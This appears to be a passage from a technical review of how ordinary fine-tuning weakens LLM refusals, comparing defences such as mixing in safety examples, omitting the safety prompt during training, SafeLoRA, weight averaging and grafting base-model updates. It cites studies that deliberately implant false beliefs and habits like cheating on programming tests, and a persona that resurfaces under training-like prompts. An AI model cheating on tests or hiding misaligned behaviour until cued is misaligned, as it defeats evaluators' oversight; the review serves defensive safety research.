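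Audio models show a similar split. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned models that take spoken questions, keeping the sound encoder frozen. The refusal signal collapsed in late layers of the two models they examined internally. In one of them, training on 25 percent of a set of recordings raised the unsafe-answer rate from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, while training on transcripts of the same recordings lowered it to 2.1 percent and preserved the signal. They conclude that fine-tuned audio models still detect harm, whereas fine-tuned text models lose both detection and refusal. Cao and colleagues' results contradict the claim about text models. The claim about audio models is also weakened because a frozen sound encoder doesn't prove that the language model behind it still recognises harm.

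### Bringing refusals back

Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the unsafe-answer rate to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, it took 50. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a single example restored safety to its earlier level, even in models whose training data included harmful examples.

Such quick recovery is consistent with the alignment having been overridden, but a model that learned to refuse everything would also score zero. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes this problem. After training models on refusals, the researchers could not tell whether safety had survived or the models were refusing indiscriminately. Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal after recovery. They checked general ability with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which software usually scores by comparing the probabilities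 of the answers. A model might therefore keep its score while refusing harmless requests in conversation.

Even before the recovery, the specially aligned Llama versions scored only 28 to 31 percent on MMLU after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. The recovery left those scores roughly unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 11 and 13 points in the two versions with 10,000 added refusals.

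Refusals can also return without any change to the weights. When Guo and colleagues started each reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry", the unsafe-answer rate fell from 85.7 to 34.8 percent in the Llama version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000 refusals. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so that knowledge must have survived fine-tuning. But an apology had an equally large effect in the base models that Qi and colleagues tested, so the phrase could work even if no alignment survived.

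A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests is a better test, because the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Roh and colleagues used such a prompt and reduced unsafe answers to near zero on one of their two benchmarks. If the models still answered harmless requests normally, that would be strong evidence that they could still recognize harmful ones.

Other methods add something derived from the original assistant to the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues learned a small correction to the output scores by comparing an assistant with its base model. After fine-tuning the assistant on examples that changed its stated identity, they reattached the correction, and harmful answers fell from 96 to 8 percent. Adding example conversations to the prompt left the rate at 93 percent. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs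 Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original assistant's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. If such repairs succeed, they show that the fine-tuned model can still carry out a refusal, but not that it kept its own alignment, because the repair supplies part of what was missing.

### What fine-tuning can be said to overwrite

How much a surviving harm signal proves depends on whether it came from alignment training or was already in the base model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with the assistants made from them. Harmful and harmless requests were already distinguishable in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make them more so.

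Post-training did change the response to harmful requests. The MLP modules' contribution to refusal, beyond any effect on harmless requests, grew in all 18 pairs, and the last quarter of the layers supplied 64 percent of the positive contributions, up from 23 percent. The team compared refusal words with matched sets of other words, a kind of control missing from Guo and colleagues' logit lens. Before post-training, the MLP modules favoured the two groups roughly equally, but afterwards they favoured refusal words about four times as strongly as the other words.

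The ability to recognise harm seems to come mostly from pretraining, so its survival doesn't show that the alignment survived. Post-training connects this recognition to refusal, and fine-tuning on harmless data weakens the connection. Fine-tuning "overwrites" the connection in the sense that it changes the weights so that recognition no longer reliably leads to refusal, but the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

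It is less certain whether part of the connection itself remains. Ten examples might repair a damaged connection, or they might build a new one from the recognition that pretraining left behind. Guo and colleagues could have tested this by giving the same ten examples to a model that could converse but had never had safety training. If that model had needed far more examples to reach the same selective refusals, that would be evidence that some of the alignment had survived.

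The kitchen firm can use the probes without settling this question. Within each assistant that Cao and colleagues tested, the versions with the lowest retention at the end of the template were generally those whose refusals had weakened most. The firm could therefore compare several training runs without generating or judging any answers. But retention can't be used to compare safety across models. It was between 0.57 and 0.76 in the Qwen3-32B runs that weakened refusals, but below 0.5 in some versions of Gemma whose harmful compliance rose only slightly.

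## What protects an assistant's alignment during fine-tuning

Every precaution against losing refusals assumes a reason they disappear, so whether it works is evidence about the cause. If refusals fade because the new data contain none, mixing in examples of refusals should help. If the model ties its new behavior to the prompt used in training, using a different prompt after training should help. If large weight updates cause the loss, a smaller update should be safer. Each of these precautions has worked in some experiments, but a few attempts have made assistants less safe.

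### Mixing refusals into the data

Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, this time mixing in some of Bianchi and colleagues' safety demonstrations. Alpaca alone had raised the unsafe-answer rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. The rate was 21.8 percent with 250 safety examples, 19.7 percent with 500, and 22.1 percent with 1,000. The test had 330 requests, so the last two rates differ by only eight answers, which could be chance.

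More training on refusals did not keep helping, which suggests that too little of it was not the only problem. Qi and colleagues did not expect the model's alignment to recover fully, because OpenAI had aligned the original model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on demonstrations alone may not produce the same alignment.

A larger share of safety data can protect much better against familiar kinds of harmful request. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on about 7,500 school arithmetic problems, with and without 2,483 examples from the same safety set. They tested both versions on DirectHarm4, their own list of 400 blunt harmful requests. Adding the safety examples cut the rate of unsafe answers from 11 percent to 0.25 percent.

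They also wrote 100 requests that begin like an arithmetic problem and end by asking for something harmful. The original assistant answered 4 of these unsafely, the version trained on arithmetic answered 22 unsafely, and the version with safety examples answered 14 unsafely. This supports the idea that training most weakens refusals of requests that resemble the new data. The safety examples, which were short, direct demands, protected the model much less when a harmful request looked like its new task.

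The source of the examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example, drawn from the public datasets BeaverTails and Aegis, for every 100 task examples. The table shows unsafe-answer rates averaged over their seven tasks. "Selected" examples were chosen using DataRx, a method they developed.

| Assistant | No safety data | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
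|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three assistants less safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy data, which is plausible because BeaverTails contains unsafe answers as well as safe ones. But bad answers may not be the whole reason, since two other selection methods that first filtered the dataset for refusals of harmful requests still left Llama at 27.9 and 31.1 percent, worse than with no safety data.

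To find the most useful requests, the team split harmful requests from Aegis into "easy" ones that the assistant already refused and "hard" ones that it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so only the requests differed. Hard examples led to lower unsafe-answer rates than easy ones in all three assistants. This is consistent with how the training loss works, since training on a refusal to which the model already assigns high probability barely changes the weights. DataRx extends this idea by comparing the model's internal activations for its own reply and for the safe reply, and choosing the examples where they differ most.

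Adding safety data changed task accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points in most cases. The larger drawback was over-refusal, which generally rose as the models became safer.

Developers rarely publish the data they used to align a model, so *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes collecting the assistant's own answers before fine-tuning and mixing those in as a substitute. Zhang and colleagues had the assistant rewrite the safe replies in its own words. For Llama, this lowered the rate with BeaverTails from 59.2 to 21.5 percent but raised it with Aegis from 7.5 to 12.2 percent. Rewriting seems to help when the original examples are poor but weaken them when they are already good.

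Adding general safety data can also fail to protect alignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned acceptable behaviour from research data and then misapplied it where privacy mattered. The researchers added between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples, but misbehaviour stayed high even when these outnumbered the task data four to one, and it did not fall steadily as they added more.

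### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Developers often place a safety prompt before each conversation, telling the assistant to be helpful but avoid harmful content. Lyu and colleagues propose fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only when the model is in use. They found that the usual advice, to train with the same prompt that customers' conversations will have, can be a mistake.

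Their main experiment again fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the arithmetic problems. They trained for six epochs, repeated each run with three seeds, and tested every version with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt. The table shows unsafe-answer rates on DirectHarm4.

| Version | Tested without safety prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 2.75% | 0% |
| Trained without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
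| Trained with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and testing gave the worst result. Using it only in testing lowered the rate from 18.08 to 1.08 percent, but arithmetic accuracy also fell, from 33.5 to 30.0 percent. Before fine-tuning, the assistant solved 6.5 percent of the problems with the safety prompt, so the model trained without the prompt kept 87 percent of the improvement.

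A safety prompt makes models safer by itself, which could explain the good result. But the bottom row shows that the mismatch matters too. The model trained with the prompt became safer when the team removed it.

After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on arithmetic without the safety prompt, adding the prompt lowered its unsafe-answer rate from 22.75 to 4.5 percent. The prompt had a similar effect before training, when it lowered the rate from 27.25 to 0.75 percent, so a fairer comparison is between the two training methods with the prompt in use. The model trained with the prompt had a rate of 27 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the model trained without it, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.1 and 72.4 percent. Removing the prompt from the model trained with it raised the rate to 36.25 percent.

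Training without the safety prompt and adding it afterward also worked on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, though the team ran that experiment only once. When tested with the prompt, the Llama model trained with it gave unsafe answers 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the one trained without it. The model trained without the prompt was also more accurate on both sets of science questions.

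A likely reason is that fine-tuning makes direct answers more probable after the particular text that precedes them in the data. If every training example opens with the safety prompt, the model sees that prompt followed by thousands of answers and no refusals, and the prompt stops acting as a cue for caution. If the prompt is absent from the data, it keeps more of its old effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) expresses the general idea as a ratio:

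$$k = \frac{\text{change in behaviour under another prompt}}{\text{change in behaviour under the training prompt}}$$

$k$ often lies between 0 and 1, because what a model learns in one context carries over only partly to another. For the Llama model trained without the safety prompt, the unsafe-answer rate rose by 8.25 points when tested without the prompt and 1.08 points when tested with it, so $k$ was about 0.13. Arithmetic skill evidently carried over much better. Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand why the model transfers arithmetic skill but not unsafe answering.

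The finding is also evidence about whether fine-tuning erases alignment or overrides it. On the 100 harmful requests disguised as arithmetic, the prompt lowered the number of unsafe answers from 22 to 5. It did not ruin the model's arithmetic, as it would have if it had made the model refuse everything. The fine-tuned model could still distinguish a harmful request from an ordinary problem, even when the two looked alike.

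The protection lasts only while the prompt is present. Without it, the Llama model's rate is 11 percent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how much a test with the wrong prompt can miss. In that study, GPT-4.1 was trained on data with an undesirable persona, under a system prompt meant to explain the persona away. The persona often vanished in tests without a system prompt, but in one evaluation it appeared nearly 100 percent of the time under prompts resembling the one from training. Those data were far from harmless, but a weaker habit of answering unsafely could reappear in the same way.

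A company that runs a fine-tuning service can also deliberately create a cue that makes the model cautious. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that puts a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before the safety examples in a customer's data. The company then adds the same prefix to every request. This works only while the company controls both training and use, so it is of little use to someone who downloads an open model and runs it independently.

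### Smaller steps and fewer directions

Better training settings may prevent much of the loss of alignment. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps lowered the unsafe-answer rate from 16 to about 5 percent without hurting performance. The researchers counted unsafe answers by searching for keywords, so the figures may be rough. Like the earlier experiment with warm-up, the result suggests that large, unstable updates are one cause of the loss.

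The effect of a low learning rate on task results is less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the higher rate usually gave better results. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for Llama-3-8B on Alpaca. Fine-tuning at a suitable rate raised its measure of unsafe answers by only about 3 points, while a higher rate damaged both safety and answer quality. Developers should therefore try several rates rather than assume that the most accurate version will also be the least safe.

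LoRA alone does not reliably protect an assistant's alignment during fine-tuning. Despite its title, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) concerns the reverse task of adding safety to a reasoning model. LoRA can help in particular cases. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples made Llama-3.1-8B's refusals collapse, while using LoRA on the same examples helped preserve them.

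Another option is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions, but only for the first few tokens of a reply. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025), which shows the model part of each training answer in advance, reports that safety falls as the probabilities of these tokens move away from the original model's. That fits the account of shallow alignment, but it is a correlation. A model whose predictions for the first tokens have changed a lot has probably changed a lot elsewhere too.

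### SafeLoRA and the search for a safety direction

SafeLoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues introduced, tries to restrict the direction of the update. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the assistant's:

$$V = W_{\text{assistant}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

The difference $V$ contains everything that post-training changed, and SafeLoRA treats it as a guide to safe directions. After ordinary LoRA training, it computes a filtered version of each layer's update $\Delta W$:

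$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. If the original and filtered updates point in sufficiently different directions, SafeLoRA uses the filtered one. Otherwise, it leaves the layer alone. The method needs no safety data and no further training. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that updates pointing away from $V$ are the root cause of lost safety.

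In tests of SafeLoRA, training on Alpaca raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's average harm score from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, and SafeLoRA lowered it to 1.09. It also raised the model's conversation score from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely helped, but the tests seem to have added only about ten to some 50,000 examples. When the training data was harmless chat summaries, SafeLoRA lowered Llama-2's harm score from 1.27 to 1.06 with no loss of summary quality. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the harm score only from 1.16 to 1.15, and summary quality fell slightly.

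Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA by the same standard as ordinary LoRA. The table compares the most accurate version from each method.

| Task and assistant | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Unsafe answers, LoRA | Unsafe answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 1B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 8B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 4B | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
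| Arithmetic, Qwen 8B | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Science, Llama 1B | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Science, Llama 8B | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Science, Qwen 8B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA did well on arithmetic, especially for the Qwen models, which became both safer and more accurate. On science questions, it made both 8-billion-parameter models less accurate and less safe. For the larger Llama on arithmetic, the safest SafeLoRA version gave unsafe answers only 2.5 percent of the time, but it lost most of what the model had learned, solving 49.7 percent of the problems compared with 45.9 percent before fine-tuning.

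This suggests that SafeLoRA may work partly by undoing the fine-tuning, and its formula supports that reading. The matrix $C$ multiplies the update along each principal direction of $V$ by $\sigma^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\sigma$ is the size of $V$ in that direction. These factors add up to $\lVert V\rVert_F$. For example, if a layer has 4,096 directions and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is 3, the average factor is less than 0.001, so the filter removes nearly all of the update outside the few strongest directions.

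Hsu and colleagues also tried a true projection, which doesn't shrink what it keeps, and got almost the same harm score on Alpaca. This seems to be evidence against shrinkage as the explanation, but it is unclear what the projection removed, because a true projection onto the directions of $V$ changes nothing if $V$ is a square matrix with full rank.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the strongest directions of $V$ are specific to safety. They trained assistants on mathematics problems and, separately, on unsafe answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This gave better mathematics and more harmful answers than keeping the part along random directions that preserved as much of the update. After training on a mixed dataset, removing the part along the directions from $V$ reduced both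 skill and harm. They conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, and that a filter based on them limits how much behaviour changes but can't select the good changes.

*AsFT* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It penalises the part of the update that points away from the difference between the assistant's weights and the base model's. Strengthening this penalty reduced harmful answers while task accuracy held up. Penalising the part along the difference did not help. However, if most of an ordinary update points away from that difference, the first penalty also shrinks the update much more than the second. Comparing updates of equal size would show whether the direction matters.

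### Averaging with the original assistant

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original assistant's comes close to testing size alone. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use a weighted average, which simplifies to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,(\theta + \Delta\theta) = \theta + \alpha\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $\theta$ and $\Delta\theta$ are again the assistant's weights and the update, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Averaging therefore keeps the direction of the update and shortens it. (Grafting also adds a weight update to an assistant, but one learned on the base model.)

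The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on four tasks, with three seeds each. The table shows task scores and the rate of unsafe answers to Qi and colleagues' 330 requests. The original assistant answered 1.2 percent of them unsafely.

| Task | Score, original | Score, fine-tuned | Score, averaged | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.8% | 6.4% |
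| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Writing code | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Averaging removed much of the damage without lowering any of the task scores. The medical score measures only how closely the model's answers resemble doctors' replies, so accuracy could fall without lowering the score. The best values of $\alpha$ for medical advice were around 0.5 to 0.6. Larger values led to more unsafe answers.

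These results broadly fit the curvature theory. Its formula makes the loss of alignment proportional to the square of the update's length, so halving the update should leave a quarter of the loss. In the medical task, averaging left only about a thirteenth of the rise in unsafe answers. The difference isn't surprising, because the formula measures changes in log-probability, while the test counts whole answers. If a refusal becomes less likely but is still the model's most likely reply, the test records no loss.

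SLERP and DARE, which combine the weights in more elaborate ways, left the medical model at 24.3 and 23.4 percent. The team chose $\alpha$ for task performance in each case, so these methods may have kept more of the update. Simple averaging also helped Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which had lost less safety. The team tested no model above 8 billion parameters. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* recommends a related technique that keeps a running average of the weights during training, and it reports better results than methods that add safety data.

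### What the kitchen firm should do

The firm can start with the easiest precautions. It should train with LoRA, try a few modest learning rates, and raise the rate gradually at the start. It should leave any safety prompt out of its 2,000 pairs and add one when customers use the model. Since the firm runs the chat service itself, it can include the prompt in every conversation. Unlike the safety prompt, the developer's chat markers should be the same in training and in use.

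Safety examples take more work. The firm would add only 20 at Zhang and colleagues' ratio, but roughly 660 at Lyu and colleagues' ratio of about one for every three task examples. A small, well-chosen set seems the better start. The firm could give the original assistant a varied list of harmful requests, keep the ones it answers badly, and write careful refusals for them. Some should begin as ordinary kitchen questions and turn harmful at the end, since safety examples with short, direct requests did little to protect the arithmetic model against requests like these. Including harmless requests that sound alarming would help limit over-refusal.

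After training, the firm can average the fine-tuned model's weights with the original assistant's at several values of $\alpha$, which takes minutes and needs no new data. SafeLoRA also takes little compute if the developer has published the base model, but its results are mixed, so the firm should test it as one more candidate. There is little evidence on how these precautions work together.

The firm has to measure safety again after fine-tuning because none of these methods worked reliably across models and data. The same number of safety examples nearly tripled Llama's unsafe-answer rate or cut it by more than half, depending on the dataset. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know they are releasing a less safe model. Averaging the weights or changing the safety prompt also alters how the model behaves, so the firm should repeat the safety test after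 doing either.

A single safety test is not enough to check a fine-tuned model. Lyu and colleagues' arithmetic model, trained and tested without a safety prompt, gave unsafe answers to 0.26 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used test, but to 11 percent of those in DirectHarm4. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) warns that a good average can hide serious failures on a small, important group of requests. The firm should therefore check the results for each category of request separately and include harmful requests written like its customers' messages. It should run the tests both with the safety prompt and with the plain format used in training, where any unsafe habits are most likely to show.

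## The same training data put into a base model and into an assistant

Most of the experiments so far started from only one kind of checkpoint. Studies of lost refusals fine-tuned assistants, and studies of conversational structure fine-tuned base models, with different data and different tests. A few studies fine-tuned the base and assistant versions of one model on the same data, which gives a fairer comparison. Many of these also tried adding the weight update learned by the base model to the assistant, which Nutter and colleagues call grafting.

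### Adding the base model's update to the assistant

Suppose $\theta_B$ is the base model's weights, $\theta_A$ is the assistant's, and $\Delta_B$ is the update that some new data produce in the base model. The grafted model's weights are

$$\theta_A + \Delta_B = \theta_B + \Delta_B + (\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Researchers compute the left side. The right side is the same sum in another order, starting with the base model, then adding the changes from the new training and finally all the changes from post-training. A graft therefore approximates a model that had the new training before post-training, without repeating the post-training.

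The equation is exact, but a graft only approximates doing the new training first and post-training second. Let $P(\theta)$ be the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights $\theta$. Training in that order would give $\theta_B + \Delta_B + P(\theta_B + \Delta_B)$, whereas a graft uses $P(\theta_B)$ as the last term. The two match only if the new training doesn't alter what post-training does afterwards. Post-training can weaken what a model learned just before it, as happened with the constitutional documents, and a graft avoids that loss.

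Fine-tuning the assistant directly gives $\theta_A + \Delta_A$. This training computes gradients at the assistant's weights, so $\Delta_A$ can be quite different from $\Delta_B$.

The idea comes partly from work on languages other than English. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) named the difference $\theta_A - \theta_B$ the chat vector. They trained the base version of Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's assistant and Meta's base model. GPT-4 graded the result at 7.03 out of 10 on 80 questions in Chinese, although the model had never trained on a Chinese demonstration. The same Chinese base model scored 6.13 after fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese demonstrations, and 7.37 with both the demonstrations and the chat vector. However, the models sometimes answered Chinese questions in English.

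Fine-tuning updates can also transfer between versions of a model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the update that turned Llama 3.0 8B into an assistant and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on IFEval rose by 46.9 percent, and the resulting model beat Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. In controlled experiments, they found that such transfers work best when the two models are linearly connected, which roughly means that weights on a straight line between them also produce working models.

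### Two thousand examples in both checkpoints

Wu and colleagues tested grafting with ordinary fine-tuning data. They selected 2,000 high-quality demonstrations covering many subjects, a dataset similar in size to the kitchen firm's, and trained each assistant directly on them. They also trained the matching base model on the same data and grafted its update onto the assistant, a procedure they call Shadow-FT. Both methods require the same amount of training.

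With LoRA, direct training lowered Qwen-3-4B's average on seven mathematics tests from 73.8 to 71.2, while the graft raised it to 75.9. On three coding tests, direct training lowered the score from 66.4 to 59.6, while the graft raised it to 69.7. The table shows overall averages for several assistants across mathematics, coding and general knowledge, with LoRA and full fine-tuning results combined.

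| Assistant | Before training | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Grafting had a clear advantage over direct training mainly where direct training did harm, and the two methods usually gave similar results where it helped. Direct training did slightly better for Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, although Wu and colleagues describe grafting as consistently better.

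The evidence that grafting avoids harm is also stronger than the evidence that it adds skill. Two-thirds of the graft's improvement to Qwen-3-4B's average score on the seven mathematics tests came from AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems. The model's score there rose from 18.9 to 28.9 percent, or about three more problems. The drop from direct training also appeared on the larger tests, including a fall from 82.3 to 77.3 percent on a set of 500 problems.

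Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) also compared the two methods while developing their own in *GIFT*. They trained four assistants on 2,000 worked mathematics solutions, using LoRA. Direct training lowered the average score of all four and roughly halved it for three, including Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 41.3 to 21.2 percent. The team sampled answers with a lot of randomness, which they say magnifies such damage. Grafting slightly improved three assistants but lowered Qwen2.5-7B to 38.0 percent. A graft can therefore damage a strong assistant too, though in this case much less than direct training did.

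The kitchen firm could use this method if the developer has published both the base model and the assistant. It would train the base model on its 2,000 pairs, formatted with the assistant's chat template, and add the resulting update to the assistant. Some developers publish only the assistant. Qwen3-32B, for example, has no public base version, so nobody outside the company can use this method on it.

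### Why the same data disturb the assistant more

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-8B on the same 2,000 demonstrations. At the start of training, the assistant's loss was 22.6 percent higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. The assistant's gradient then shrank quickly. By the end of training, the two gradients were about the same size, but the assistant's loss was still 2.4 percent higher.

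An assistant can predict demonstrations worse than a base model does because post-training concentrates its probability on its own way of answering, leaving little for an equally good answer in another style. A base model spreads its probability over many styles, so it gives few tokens in the data a very low probability. Wu and colleagues conclude that the assistant's earlier training makes new knowledge harder to learn, but a mismatch in style would produce the same curves.

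Ruan and colleagues' own method supports the idea that surprising tokens do much of the damage. They train the base model, but weight each token $y_t$ of a reply by $q_t$, the probability that the assistant gives it after the request $x$ and the earlier tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} q_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token gets almost full weight in training if the assistant gives it a probability of 0.9, and almost none if the probability is 0.01. The update is then grafted as usual. With this weighting, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9 percent, slightly above its original 41.3. It scored 38.0 with no weighting and 41.0 when the weights came from the base model's probabilities instead. Most of the improvement over the unweighted graft therefore came from giving unlikely tokens less weight, and a smaller part came from using the assistant to identify them.

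### Documents in place of demonstrations

Nutter and colleagues trained on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company reports, that a language model wrote about an invented situation. Safety researchers use such documents to give a model a false belief or bad habit and then study the result. The documents are plain text without a chat template, so they resemble a base model's original training data rather than what an assistant sees in use. In *The Future of Facts*, training on plain sentences had already damaged instruction following.

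Besides general ability, the team measured expression, belief and reality drift. To measure expression, they sent each model 200 requests chosen to bring out the trained behaviour, and a judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. To measure belief, they compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after questions about real things such as penicillin and made-up ones such as "tavoxidine". Reality drift is their term for a model starting to rate unrelated made-up things as real.

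The third measure is the consistency of the model's preferences. The team had each model choose between pairs from a list of 500 items, fitted a statistical model to the choices, and calculated its decisiveness:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,|2P(x \succ y) - 1|\,\big]$$

Here $P(x \succ y)$ is the fitted probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. A model that picks at random has a probability of 0.5 for each pair and a decisiveness of 0. A model that picks the same item in each pair nine times in ten has a decisiveness of 0.8. Decisiveness doesn't depend on which items the model prefers, so a drop suggests damage and not just a change in preferences.

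The table gives the main results, all on a scale of 100. "Gap" is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones, and a smaller gap means more reality drift. The first two groups are averaged over four trained habits, such as self-promotion or cheating on programming tests. The third is averaged over five false facts, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics.

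| Training and model | Version | Expression or belief | Gap | Decisiveness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits, Qwen3-14B | Untouched assistant | 24.5 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| | Trained directly | 60.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 75.1 |
| | Grafted | 53.6 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 77.6 |
| Habits, Llama-3.3-70B | Untouched assistant | 27.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| | Trained directly | 74.6 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 72.7 |
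| | Grafted | 42.5 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| False facts, Qwen3-14B | Untouched assistant | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| | Trained directly | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 | 63.6 |
| | Trained directly, stopped early | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 | 66.3 |
| | Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 78.1 |

Direct training distorted unrelated beliefs. Although none of the training documents was meant to teach anything about Harry Potter, Qwen3-14B trained directly on the habits put the chance that he was real at 55 percent, compared with 25 percent for the grafted version and 1 percent for the untouched assistant.

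A graft might do less damage only because it has less effect overall. This is a serious worry for Llama, since the grafted version expressed the habits far less. The false-facts experiment controls for this better. Nutter and colleagues saved the directly trained model at intervals and picked the earliest version that matched the graft's belief in the false facts on open-ended questions. That version had lost about half of its decisiveness, while the graft had lost about a twelfth.

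A simpler method also prevents part of the damage. In a test with Qwen3-14B, the team put a short tag in front of every document and left the tag out of the loss, so the model could associate the strange content with the tag. With the tag, the probability that the directly trained model assigned to "real" for made-up things fell from 58.8 to 27.7 percent, and the grafted model's fell from 23.2 to 9.7 percent. The tag also reduced expression of the trained habit by 12.8 points in the directly trained model and 9.6 points in the grafted one.

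The largest model in the study was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters. Direct training lowered its decisiveness from 67.7 to 56.8. Grafting lowered it less, to 63.4, and the grafted model expressed the habit slightly more than the directly trained one. The team trained only one habit with one seed at that size, so this result is more a useful check than a separate finding.

### Comparing a graft with the real order of training

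A graft is meant to imitate training before post-training, so Nutter and colleagues ran the real sequence for comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 200,000 demonstrations. They trained a control model the same way, but with web text in place of the documents. They also trained the control directly on the documents and, separately, grafted the documents' effect onto it.

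The graft only roughly reproduced the results of the real sequence. It expressed the concern for animals much more strongly, scoring 72 on the expression scale, compared with 46 for the real sequence and 29 for the control. On school arithmetic, the real sequence scored 92 percent, the control 82, the graft 65, and direct training 3. The real sequence caused almost no reality drift, while the graft caused about two-thirds as much as direct training.

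The collapse in arithmetic depended heavily on the learning rate. With the rate cut to a fifth of its original value, the directly trained model solved 87 percent of the problems and still scored 56.7 for expression, higher than the real sequence. This was a single run, but it suggests that a lower learning rate can prevent some of the harm that might otherwise be blamed on the starting point. The studies of lost refusals had similar trouble with high learning rates.

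### One update at each stage of post-training

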